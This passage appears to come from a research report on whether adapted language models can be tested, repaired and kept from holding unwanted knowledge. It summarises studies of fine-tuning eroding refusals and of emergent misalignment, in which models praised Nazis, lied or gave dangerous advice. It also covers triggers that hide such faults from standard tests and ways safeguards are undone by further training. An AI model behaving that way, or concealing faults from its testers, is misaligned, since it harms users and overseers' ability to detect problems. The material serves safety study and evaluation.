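Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three conditions under which communication between agents can be worthwhile: the agents have different information, an outside tool can verify their work, or different models make different mistakes. Having different information isn't enough. When a test divided the evidence among five agents, they found the right answer 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing among the four options. One agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. A law firm that can lawfully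 give one model every document should usually do so. If confidentiality forces the firm to divide the documents, it needs separate agents, but the results may be much less accurate.

Most of these experiments use the same model in every role, so they test whether dividing the work helps but don't settle whether several cheap models can beat one expensive model for the same money. That depends on prices as well as on how the job divides. For now, a single agent is more cost-effective on work it can already do fairly well, and teams are most promising on work that splits into parallel searches or has results that can be checked reliably.

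## Whether an adapted model can be tested and repaired in parts

Kimi K3 and Harvey's adapter for it are separate files from separate companies, but it may not be possible to oversee them separately. Under separate oversight, testers would examine the base model once and rely on the result for every product built on it. If a product misbehaved, its builder would correct the adapter and recheck only the behaviour it meant to change. If that failed, the builder would replace one file and keep the other.

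An adapter can't run alone, so testers can examine only the base model or the two together. How much work they save by testing the base model first depends on how much of its behaviour survives the later training.

### Safety results before and after adaptation

Developers usually train general models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can weaken this tendency even when the builder means well and the data is harmless. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in four small models by training adapters on ordinary data about one subject at a time, then checking how often each derived model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven tests. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

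| Base model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

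The larger Llama model refused about 80% of harmful requests, but the legal model derived from it refused about 52%, so a company that relied on the base model's results would overestimate how often its legal assistant refuses such requests. The subject of the training is a poor predictor of the damage, since training on code lowered one model's refusal rate by 64.5 points and another's by only 0.3. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smallest changes may be noise. The figures are also averages, and results can differ widely between tests. The medical version of the larger Llama model refused 79.5% of the requests in one test and 22.1% in another.

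Harmless training can also make a model refuse more. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on the same 1,000 harmless questions and answers in nine languages, and tested more than 350 versions. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, usually complied with fewer harmful requests after training, perhaps because the training had damaged it in general. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed when trained and tested in English, but after training in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Most of the Gemma-3-4B versions trained in other languages looked safer than the original when tested in English, so an English test would have been falsely reassuring.

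The evidence is mixed on whether medical versions of models are less safe than the general ones. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, Qwen3-32B scores 6.40 for safety and a published medical version scores 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) likewise reports that a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than its base on every safety measure. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which compares more pairs of medical and general models, finds no significant difference overall. The UltraMedical model was consistently safer than its general counterpart, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

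*Lost in Refusal* (2026) found that fine-tuning raised a model's rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 points, as judged by another model, while random weight changes of the same size had no detectable effect. Safeguards can weaken even when fine-tuning succeeds at its intended task. In another experiment, training on news summaries made a model better at summarising but still raised the unsafe rate by 4.5 points.

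General safety tests can also miss a fault that matters for a particular product. Seth and colleagues trained a lending assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusals of harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, and the quality of its decisions improved. But on prompts that invited unfair lending, the share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The base model already had this fault, despite its high refusal rate.

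All of these measurements are somewhat fragile. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that trivial changes to the training set-up could change a model's safety score by a surprising amount. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions can change with the choice of test or judge. A builder should therefore repeat the training and the tests before trusting a small difference in either direction.

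Most of these experiments used adapters. Full fine-tuning probably wouldn't preserve the base model's results any better, because Biderman and colleagues found that it erodes a model's other abilities more than adapters do. Testing the base is still useful, because without it nobody can tell which faults the builder added. But builders can't share the cost of safety testing as they share the cost of pretraining, because each derived model needs its own test. If a thorough test cost $200,000 (an invented figure) and a hundred builders each adapted the same base, testing all their models would cost $20 million.

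### A narrow lesson with wide effects

The lending assistant got worse at something close to what it was trained on. Changing how a model handles one subject can sometimes affect distant subjects too.

*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes, which the user had not asked for and was not warned about. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues or advocates aims that its developers and users would reject. Here the misalignment was "emergent" because the training data contained no examples of it outside programming.

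*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate of how widespread the problem was, and it is still high for a product that answers thousands of questions a day.

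For comparison, Betley's team also trained models on secure code. These did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code alone does not explain the effect. The team also did not find the effect in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Apparently it matters whether the assistant in the training examples seems to be betraying its user.

A second paper from 2025, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by Turner and colleagues, produced the effect with much smaller changes. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the team trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. The models became broadly misaligned, and a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, could be enough to cause this. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in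 Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that rank-1 adapters in a few layers had the same effect even in models with only half a billion weights.

### Why few weights can affect many inputs

Even a small adapter can change a model's behaviour on subjects the adapter was never trained for, because its size limits how many different changes it can make, but not how many inputs those changes affect.

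In a rank-1 adapter, the matrix A has a single row, a, and B has a single column, b. For every input x, the layer's output becomes

h = Wx + b(a·x)

The number a·x measures how much x overlaps with a, and the adapter adds that multiple of b.

Suppose a layer describes each input with three numbers, which measure how much the input involves code, requests for help, and history. Real layers use thousands of numbers, and few have such clear meanings. Each training step moves a along the inputs used in that step. Programming requests are also requests for help, so training on insecure code might produce a = (3, 1, 0), along with some b that makes harmful answers more likely.

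| Input | x | a·x | What the adapter adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming request | (3, 1, 0) | 10 | 10b |
| Request for medical advice | (0, 3, 1) | 3 | 3b |
| Statement about a battle | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | Nothing |

The medical question gets 30% of the push that the programming request gets, although nobody trained the adapter on medicine. The adapter would have no effect on medical questions only if the second entry of a were zero, and nothing in the training data moved it towards zero. If the builder added good answers to medical questions to the training data, the errors on those examples would do so.

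A shift matters only if it is large enough to change the model's output, and later layers may amplify or cancel it. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/64 of the maximum, so an input with nothing in common with the training data would hardly shift. But real inputs have a good deal in common, since even a question about code and a question about health may share a language, a polite tone and the expectation of a helpful reply.

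Some experiments are consistent with this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the training prompts, but not their content, reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average. Kaczér and colleagues also cite evidence that making a model bad in general takes a smaller change to its weights than making it bad at one thing only. If so, training is likely to produce the general fault unless something in the data rules it out.

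### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 downloadable models, training each on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version was significantly worse than the secure one. GPT-4o met this criterion, but only two of the downloadable models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met it in both training runs, and three more met it in one. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were among the largest models, and the effect generally grew with size.

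*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), however, finds no clear relationship between size and susceptibility to misalignment across eight downloadable models. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible. The training data also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they trained became significantly misaligned, partly because their test includes questions about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the training.

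A law firm could train its assistant on careless or dishonest work without meaning to, because a large archive of past work may contain such examples. Kaczér and colleagues note that even training on unpopular aesthetic preferences has triggered the effect. Careful data cleaning reduces the risk, but a builder can't rule it out just by looking for dangerous content.

### Limiting the spread

The simplest remedy is to stop training earlier. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task after eight of 40 steps, with no detectable misalignment elsewhere. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in five of the seven runs where it appeared, while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Customers of a fine-tuning service often can't stop at a chosen step. For GPT-4o, the researchers instead reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default,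 which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

Early stopping worked much less well for reckless medical advice. Misalignment on the main test appeared early, and stopping in time to avoid it always meant losing more than 10% of what the model had learned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also tried several training schedules and found no strong case where one improved general alignment without raising training loss. Part of the benefit of early stopping may therefore come from learning the narrow task less thoroughly.

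Builders can also mix in ordinary data. Kaczér and colleagues found that adding randomly chosen good answers reduced emergent misalignment only moderately and made the model's replies less coherent. They got better results by choosing examples that an aligned model predicted much better than misaligned models did, and leaving out plain refusals. This method was the best overall of those they compared, because it reduced the wider misalignment without stopping the model from learning its intended task.

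Mixing ordinary data into the training set can hide a fault without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When it was instructed to format its answers as Python code, as in the training examples, the rate was 22.3%.

In another experiment, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. None of the model's answers to a user bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Training the insecure-code model further on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not fully remove the problem.

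These measures still make misaligned answers rarer, even when the prompt resembles the bad data. But testers will catch the remaining ones only if they include such prompts when they retest. An outside overseer who has not seen the training data may not know to ask about fishing.

Repairs can affect a model's other abilities, just as the original changes can. Seth and colleagues repeated the legal training of the larger Llama model with a method that protects its safeguards, and refusals rose from 52% to 94%. The model also scored ten points higher on a test of professional law than it did without the protection. A different repair, on a maths version of the same model, reduced its score on maths problems to zero. In both cases, the researchers found these effects only because they tested the model's other abilities too.

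### Removing an adapter and keeping the base

Storing an adapter in a separate file is useful in practice because it makes the adapter replaceable. If the software keeps the adapter apart from the base model, switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly. Kaczér and colleagues use this in one of their training methods, which compares the model being trained with the original. They don't need a second copy of the model because they can run the same one with the adapter off.

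If the supplier has merged the adapter into the weights, subtracting it may leave small errors because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. It adds 0.02 to a weight of 9.99 and stores 10.0. When it later subtracts 0.02, it gets 9.98 instead of 9.99. The difference may not matter, but the supplier can no longer claim to have restored the tested model. The supplier can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the original weights.

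A builder can recover the original model by switching an adapter off, but after full fine-tuning they need a saved copy of the original, which a customer of a fine-tuning service may not have.

Going back to the base model also removes whatever the adapter was trained to add. If Harvey detached its adapter because of a serious fault, it would have a working general model but not the legal skills it had paid for. To replace those skills, it would need another adapter that does the same job. A second supplier could train one for the same base, and the server could load it in place of the first. The builder would then have to test the combination again, including on subjects that neither adapter was meant to affect.

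### Replacing the base and keeping the adapter

Keeping an adapter while changing the base model is much harder. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, an adapter for the company's on-device model works with only one version of that model, so developers have to retrain it for each new version, using that version's toolkit. An adapter takes up about 160 megabytes. Apple advises developers to try instructions and tools first, partly because of the retraining, and to check each adapter for safety.

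Developers could retrain their adapters only while Apple kept supplying toolkits. The last toolkit, version 26.0.0, does not work with version 27 of Apple's operating systems. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer whose apps used adapters asked when to expect an update. Someone evidently on Apple's staff replied that Apple no longer supported adapters from version 27 onwards. A reply in another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, points developers to a newer framework called Core AI.

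Sometimes an old adapter doesn't have the right shape for a new base model. *Heirloom* (2026), a paper on personal adapters on phones, describes an upgrade in which the new model has fewer layers and most of them have a different internal design, so the old adapter contains changes to matrices that the new model doesn't have.

An adapter that still fits an updated base model may not work, because its training depended on the old base. Suppose the right value for some output is 10. The old base produces 7, so the adapter learns to add 3. If an improved base produces 9, the old adapter raises it to 12, which is further from the right answer than the new base alone. *ReLoRA* (2026) reports that when adapters were moved from Llama 3.1 to updated versions of the same model, the results depended on the kind of update.

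Researchers are working on ways to carry adapters over to a new base model. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) describes a mathematical conversion that needs neither further training nor the original data. In the *Heirloom* method, the new model learns from the old adapted one. Either could make upgrades cheaper, but the result is a new derived model that its builder would have to test like any other.

### Adding adapters together

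Software can combine two adapters by adding both sets of changes to the base model, but Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Pause Recycling LoRAs* that this usually doesn't combine what the adapters have learned. If they are right, a builder usually can't treat adapters as true components, for example by adding one trained on tax law to one trained on a client's business to get an assistant that can use both.

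Researchers trained one adapter on who was married to whom and another on where people lived, then asked the combined model where a given person's spouse lived. Answering required facts from both adapters. The relationships were invented, so the models could not have learned them in pretraining. Accuracy stayed below 10% in models with 3 to 70 billion weights.

The formula for rank-1 adapters shows the difficulty. With two of them at the same layer, the output is

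h = Wx + b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x)

Both adapters receive the original question, x, and their contributions are added together. In a chain of components, the second would receive the first one's answer instead. Chen and colleagues prove for a simple one-layer model that the sum gives a mixture of two answers, not the answer to the combined question. A large model has many layers, so a later layer could in principle use an earlier layer's result, but the experiments suggest that this seldom happens without training for it.

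Accuracy rose to between 73% and 95% when the training data for both adapters also included worked examples of the two-step question about other people. Examples about different relationships, such as where somebody studies, helped too. Adapters can therefore work together if their builders know in advance what kind of problem the adapters will be combined to solve, but this is much weaker modularity than being able to choose parts from a catalogue.

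Combining adapters can also weaken a base model's existing strengths. Chen and colleagues added two adapters, trained on easier word problems, to a specialised mathematics model that had solved 68% of a harder set. Averaging the adapters reduced its score on the harder set to 34%, and a method that chose between them as the model ran reduced it to 27%. They think the adapters suppressed the model's tendency to work with code. A small general model improved, but only from 5% to 10%.

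In a much larger trial, *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 958 adapters that the public had already made for one Llama model and tested combinations of them on 62 tasks. The base model's mean score was 46.7%. Averaging 30 random adapters raised it to only 49.6%, while training one new adapter on 100 examples of the task instead raised it to 65.7%.

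Methods that used the same 100 examples to tune how much of each adapter to include did about as well as the new adapter. With the new adapter added to the mix, the best score was 67.5%. But when Liu and colleagues replaced the public adapters with random numbers, the score was still 67.2%, so the public adapters contributed little or no knowledge. Adapters that the team itself had trained on closely related tasks did help. For most builders, training a new adapter is simpler than searching for old ones to combine.

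Merging whole models raises similar concerns about safety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that merging a model trained to follow instructions with its base model lowered its score on a test of toxic language towards the base model's level, but hardly changed its knowledge of hazardous subjects. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that parts that are harmless individually may produce unexpected weaknesses when combined.

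Nobody can therefore certify adapters one at a time and then let customers combine them freely. Ten adapters make 45 pairs, and 1,023 combinations if customers can use any number at once. It is safer to load only one adapter at a time.

### Verdicts on the three properties

These verdicts apply inside a single derived model:

| Property | Adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Separate testing | No. The adapter can't run alone, and results for the base may not hold once it is attached | No. Results for the base may not hold, and the new training leaves no separate part to test |
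| Contained change | Not guaranteed. Good data, early stopping and broad retesting reduce the spread | Not guaranteed, with more weights free to change |
| Replaceability | Partly. The builder can remove the adapter or swap it for another made for the same base, but usually has to retrain it for a new base | Only as a whole model. Undoing the training requires a saved copy of the original |

A builder can still get all three properties between whole models, such as Harvey's specialised ones, if the models exchange only documents and text.

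## Whether knowledge can be withheld and exchanges kept visible

A builder can control which documents a model receives, but can't withhold what the model already learned in pretraining. A broad base gives every model made from it the same general knowledge, so a legal assistant, a maths tutor and a coding tool may all contain a lot of virology that none of them needs.

### What suppression leaves behind

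Developers usually deal with unwanted knowledge after pretraining, either by training the model to refuse certain requests or by using "unlearning" methods, which train it further to disrupt its handling of a subject. Both tend to suppress knowledge more than remove it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over largely unchanged abilities. It reports that existing safeguards of this kind fail within several hundred steps of further training, and often sooner.

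Harmless training can undo the suppression of knowledge, as it can with refusals. O'Brien and colleagues protected a model with circuit breaking, one of the strongest of these methods, but the protection soon stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A base developer could therefore carefully suppress knowledge of a subject and still find it intact in derived models whose builders had no interest in that subject.

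### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead keep the subject out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology that might help someone make a weapon, using a public collection of harmless documents and questions as a stand-in. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Simple software then searched the training data for those terms, and about 92% of the training documents contained too few to need a closer look. A small classifier could examine the rest and keep the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. All the filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost about $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

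To be cautious, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total, from the main stage of pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. When the models had to judge each answer to a biology question separately, without seeing the alternatives, those trained on the filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

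The filtered models also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. An attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or $68 at the same price, so computation would not stop a determined attacker. Getting good data might, because the collection of documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make.

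Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not improve the filtered models' biology scores. Derived models therefore seem to inherit a lack of knowledge much more reliably than a tendency to refuse. Every product can also share the cost of filtering, unlike the cost of most safety testing.

Filtering works less well for tendencies than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other projects in which removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the data, but not for general habits such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

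Filtering also does not stop a model from using information it receives later. The filtered models did well on the biology questions when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer. In terms of Drexler's boundary argument, filtering keeps knowledge from entering through training but not through the prompt. Circuit breaking helped here, but nothing O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. They point out that a company that runs its own model can benefit from this by keeping the sensitive knowledge in a database that only trusted users can access.

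Removing whole documents is also imprecise. A history of medicine may contain two paragraphs of clinical detail, and an English web page may contain a French sentence. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from such fragments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filtered individual tokens to try to remove medicine while keeping biology. In one version, the model processed the medical tokens as context but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

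With the placeholder, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. With whole documents removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did not do noticeably worse in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that pushes a model away from medical text, but its models have at most about a billion weights, and medicine again stands in for a dangerous subject.

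### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filtering training data removes the same knowledge from every product built on the model. If a vaccine company needs virology that other users shouldn't have, the developer has to pretrain a second model. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to train one model and then remove the subject from it.

Ordinary training lets every example adjust every weight. Gradient routing controls which weights each example can adjust. At certain layers, the developer replaces the layer's numbers h with

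m × h + (1 − m) × sg(h)

where sg is the "stop gradient" operation from the robot experiments. The result equals h whatever m is, so the model's output doesn't change. The error signal, however, passes back only where m is 1. By setting m separately for each example, the developer chooses which parts of the network learn from it.

To make a subject removable, Cloud and colleagues add spare units to some layers and train the network from scratch, steering what it learns from examples of that subject towards the spare units. They then delete those units and train the network briefly on permitted text to repair the damage.

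The damage can be considerable. In a model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 words connected with virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the units raised the model's loss by 1.69 on the biology text and by 1.94 on general text, so the initial harm was greater outside biology. After a short repair and some retraining on two biology examples, the remaining increases were 0.18 for biology and 0.03 for general text, which means the model was somewhat worse at biology but still knew much of the subject.

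The method is attractive mainly because it tolerates incomplete labels. In another test, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one position in the model's internal list of numbers. Afterwards, that position was also closely associated with "Oregon" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed. They call this absorption. Once certain units handle the labelled examples, they also help to predict similar unlabelled ones, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from.

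Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured absorption in a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled and deleted the Spanish weights after training. The model was then about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that removed only the labelled Spanish would have left the model to learn from all 144 million unlabelled tokens.

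Their version of the method blocks changes to the weights directly, which does less harm to the rest of the model. During training, it also switches off the dedicated weights for some of the permitted text, so the network learns to work without them. On Wikipedia, they confined biology knowledge to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer. At any given level of general ability, the model had less biology knowledge left than models trained on filtered articles. It needed about 5% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general ability. Restoring the biology knowledge took 350 fine-tuning steps, the same as with a strict filter, compared with 50 for a common unlearning method.

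Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects. Each layer has a large core, E₀, and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language:

output = E₀(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h)

Here each m is a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off. Text on virology always trains the virology module but trains the core only some of the time. Four switches give 16 combinations, so one pretraining run can replace 16 filtered ones. Roland and colleagues compared five of these combinations with separately filtered models and got similar results using a fifth of the training computation.

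When half of the training data had no labels, the modules withheld knowledge much better than filtering did. With the modules for unwanted subjects off, the model was about as good at those subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. For filtering, the figure was 85%. Neither figure is close to zero, partly because general text teaches a model a lot about how scientific papers read.

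With complete labels, ordinary adapters did about as well as the modules, as long as the base's pretraining had left out all four subjects. The base then lacks the sensitive knowledge and the adapter supplies it, which reverses the usual arrangement. An adapter trained on top of a broad base can't withhold what the base already contains, but a company that starts from a filtered base can add virology for one customer and remove it for the next. Unlike the modules, the adapters interfered with one another when several were on, as in the earlier experiments on adding adapters.

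Roland and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion weights, and trained the larger ones only once. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a base model into a useful assistant, and most builders would use the model after that training. Some subjects may also overlap too much to separate. A model that can explain how a vaccine works must contain some virology, however its developer divides the subjects.

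### Experts that owners can take back

Mixture-of-experts networks did badly in the earlier table of hard cases because developers train the experts together. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) trained the experts separately, to let organisations contribute private data to a shared model without handing the data over, and withdraw it later.

The process starts with a public model with 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second expert, which starts out identical to the public one. The owner then trains only the new expert, on 50 billion tokens of its own data. Because every owner trains alongside the same fixed public expert, the new experts learn to work with it and so, indirectly, with one another. Experts trained without the shared public expert became too different to combine well.

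The router also has to work without joint training. Each owner trains a short list of numbers, r, that represents its kind of text. For each token x, the finished model scores every expert by computing r·x and slightly lowers the scores of the private ones. It then runs the four experts with the highest scores. To withdraw, an owner has its expert and r deleted. Its data never affected any other weights, so nothing learned from that data remains.

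Shi and colleagues tested this by combining a public expert with seven others, for subjects such as news, code and mathematics. Over 31 tests, the public model averaged 42.4 and the combined model 52.4. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected anything else. In a smaller version with four experts, the combined model averaged 47.8. A conventional mixture of experts that had access to all the data scored 46.3 with the same training computation and 51.5 with twice as much, so keeping the data apart reduced performance fairly little.

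Running a version with three experts, all active, took 2.5 times as much computation per token as running a plain model with 7 billion weights. All the experts depend on one public model, so switching to a better base would presumably require every owner to train again.

A law firm could use this design to train an expert on its client files and run it only for its own staff. But anyone who holds the expert's weights may be able to extract some of the files. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of mathematical documents and counted how often at least one of ten attempts closely reproduced the original. A model that had never trained on the documents did so for 0.1% of them, the mathematics expert alone for 1.6%, and the combined model for 0.7%. The rate is probably lower for most data, because the expert had trained three times on this unusually small set. Even so, a rate of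 0.7% would be far too high for a law firm. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training methods that give a mathematical limit on what anyone can extract.

Withdrawing an owner's expert removes only what the model learned from the data that owner contributed. If the public expert was trained on websites that quote a newspaper's articles, removing the newspaper's expert won't remove what the public expert learned from those quotations.

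### Whether a smaller model can do less

Keeping virology out of a legal assistant also limits what the assistant can do. Drexler expected cost pressure to impose such limits anyway, and added that developers could strengthen the effect by penalising computation during training more heavily than its price justifies.

Businesses face this pressure when they replace a large model with a small one to cut running costs. A model's size limits how much it can store in total, but doesn't determine which knowledge is left out. At 2 bits per weight, the estimate used earlier for adapters, a model with 7 billion weights can store 14 billion bits, a tenth as much as one with 70 billion. A dangerous 20-page document contains about 10,000 tokens. At one bit per token, it would take up 5,000 weights, less than a millionth of the smaller model.

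How a network stores its abilities affects which ones compression removes. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark studied this in very small networks in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025). In their artificial tasks, a network receives a string of 0s and 1s and must determine whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. They trained networks on two unrelated families of these tasks, then tried to shrink each network so that it kept only its ability to do one family.

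They ranked the network's units by how much deleting each one affected the wanted task. Starting with the least important, they deleted as many as they could while a little retraining still restored that task. Often they could partly restore the unwanted task too, because the two tasks shared many units. The result varied a lot from one network to another. When they first trained the network on the wanted task with a penalty that pushed whole units towards zero, they could delete more units, and the unwanted task did not come back.

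This partly supports Drexler. Pressure to keep a network small can remove unneeded abilities if developers apply it in the right form during training, but shrinking a finished network doesn't reliably remove them. The evidence comes from toy networks, though, and few studies seem to have directly measured which abilities commercial language models lose when compressed.

Michaud and colleagues also found a reason developers may not be able to avoid broad training. One of their tasks depended on 16 positions and could be divided into four simpler tasks with four positions each. None of 40 networks trained on the hard task alone learned it within 2 billion examples, but 27 of 40 learned it when the training also included the four simpler tasks. If drafting a contract similarly depends on simpler skills that are hard to learn from contracts alone, a model trained only on contracts may never get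 good at it. The researchers call their task fairly contrived, and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

Distillation could produce a narrow model if the small model started from random weights and were trained only on a large model's answers about one subject. But the small models that Nvidia's researchers recommend start out as general models. Drexler himself thought that extensive world knowledge could improve translation. It can also improve legal work, where a dispute may depend on how a drug or a bridge failed.

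An overseer could check whether a small model is really narrow by using a test from Roland and colleagues. The overseer would fine-tune the model on about 500,000 tokens of the subject it should lack, then measure its performance on that subject again. If performance jumps close to that of an ordinary model, the earlier training had only hidden the ability.

### Messages and what they leave out

Separate models that exchange text leave a record. In Harvey's system, a log might show that Tenet sent the due-diligence model a request for clauses about a change of ownership, received four, and used three in its memo. A lawyer could check whether the omitted clause mattered. The log would not show what in Tenet's weights led to the omission, and any explanation Tenet generated might not match the computation behind it.

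Text can also have effects that no reader would predict. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examines a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers, chosen to produce a preference for cats, and the model acquired that preference. The effect came from training on the text, so it is mainly a concern when a company trains one model on another's outputs.

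An adapter adds numbers at each layer instead of sending messages, so an overseer can record the numbers but can't read them like a message log. Gradient routing might partly make up for this. Cloud and colleagues suggest watching for strong activity in the units assigned to a subject. That would show when a model was drawing on its knowledge of virology, for example, but only if the developer had planned for it before pretraining.

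### Comparing a model with its base

For models that already exist, an overseer can run a derived model and its base on the same text and look at how their internal numbers differ. Minder and colleagues did this with 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They took the numbers from the middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample and, for each of the five positions, computed

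δ = average of (h_derived − h_base)

Averaging the differences over many texts reveals any change that fine-tuning made on all of them. If fine-tuning shifts one of the numbers by 0.1 on every text, but the difference also varies by about 1 from text to text, the shift is invisible in a single sample. Over 10,000 independent samples, the random part of the average shrinks to about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, and the shift stands out. With a rank-1 adapter, which adds b(a·x), the average difference just after the adapted layer is b multiplied by the average of a·x, so it points in the direction that the adapter pushes the model.

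Minder and colleagues then converted δ into readable text in two ways. First, they fed δ back into the model in a prompt that makes the model name the nearest words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, those words included "stocks" and "investments". Second, they added a multiple of δ to the derived model's numbers while it answered an unrelated request, which exaggerates the effect of the fine-tuning. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on number sequences, with this addition, replied with something about "cozy cat coffee".

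To measure how useful this is, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned to do. The agent could also ask each model and its base model some questions. Other agents could only ask questions and compare the ordinary answers.

| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Found the general aim | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|---|
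| Comparison of internal numbers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Comparison of internal numbers | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the comparison did much better even when it couldn't ask any questions. It did less well on the models most relevant to safety, the six of the 33 that had been trained on the kinds of bad advice that can cause emergent misalignment. From the comparison alone, it reliably detected a problem in three of them.

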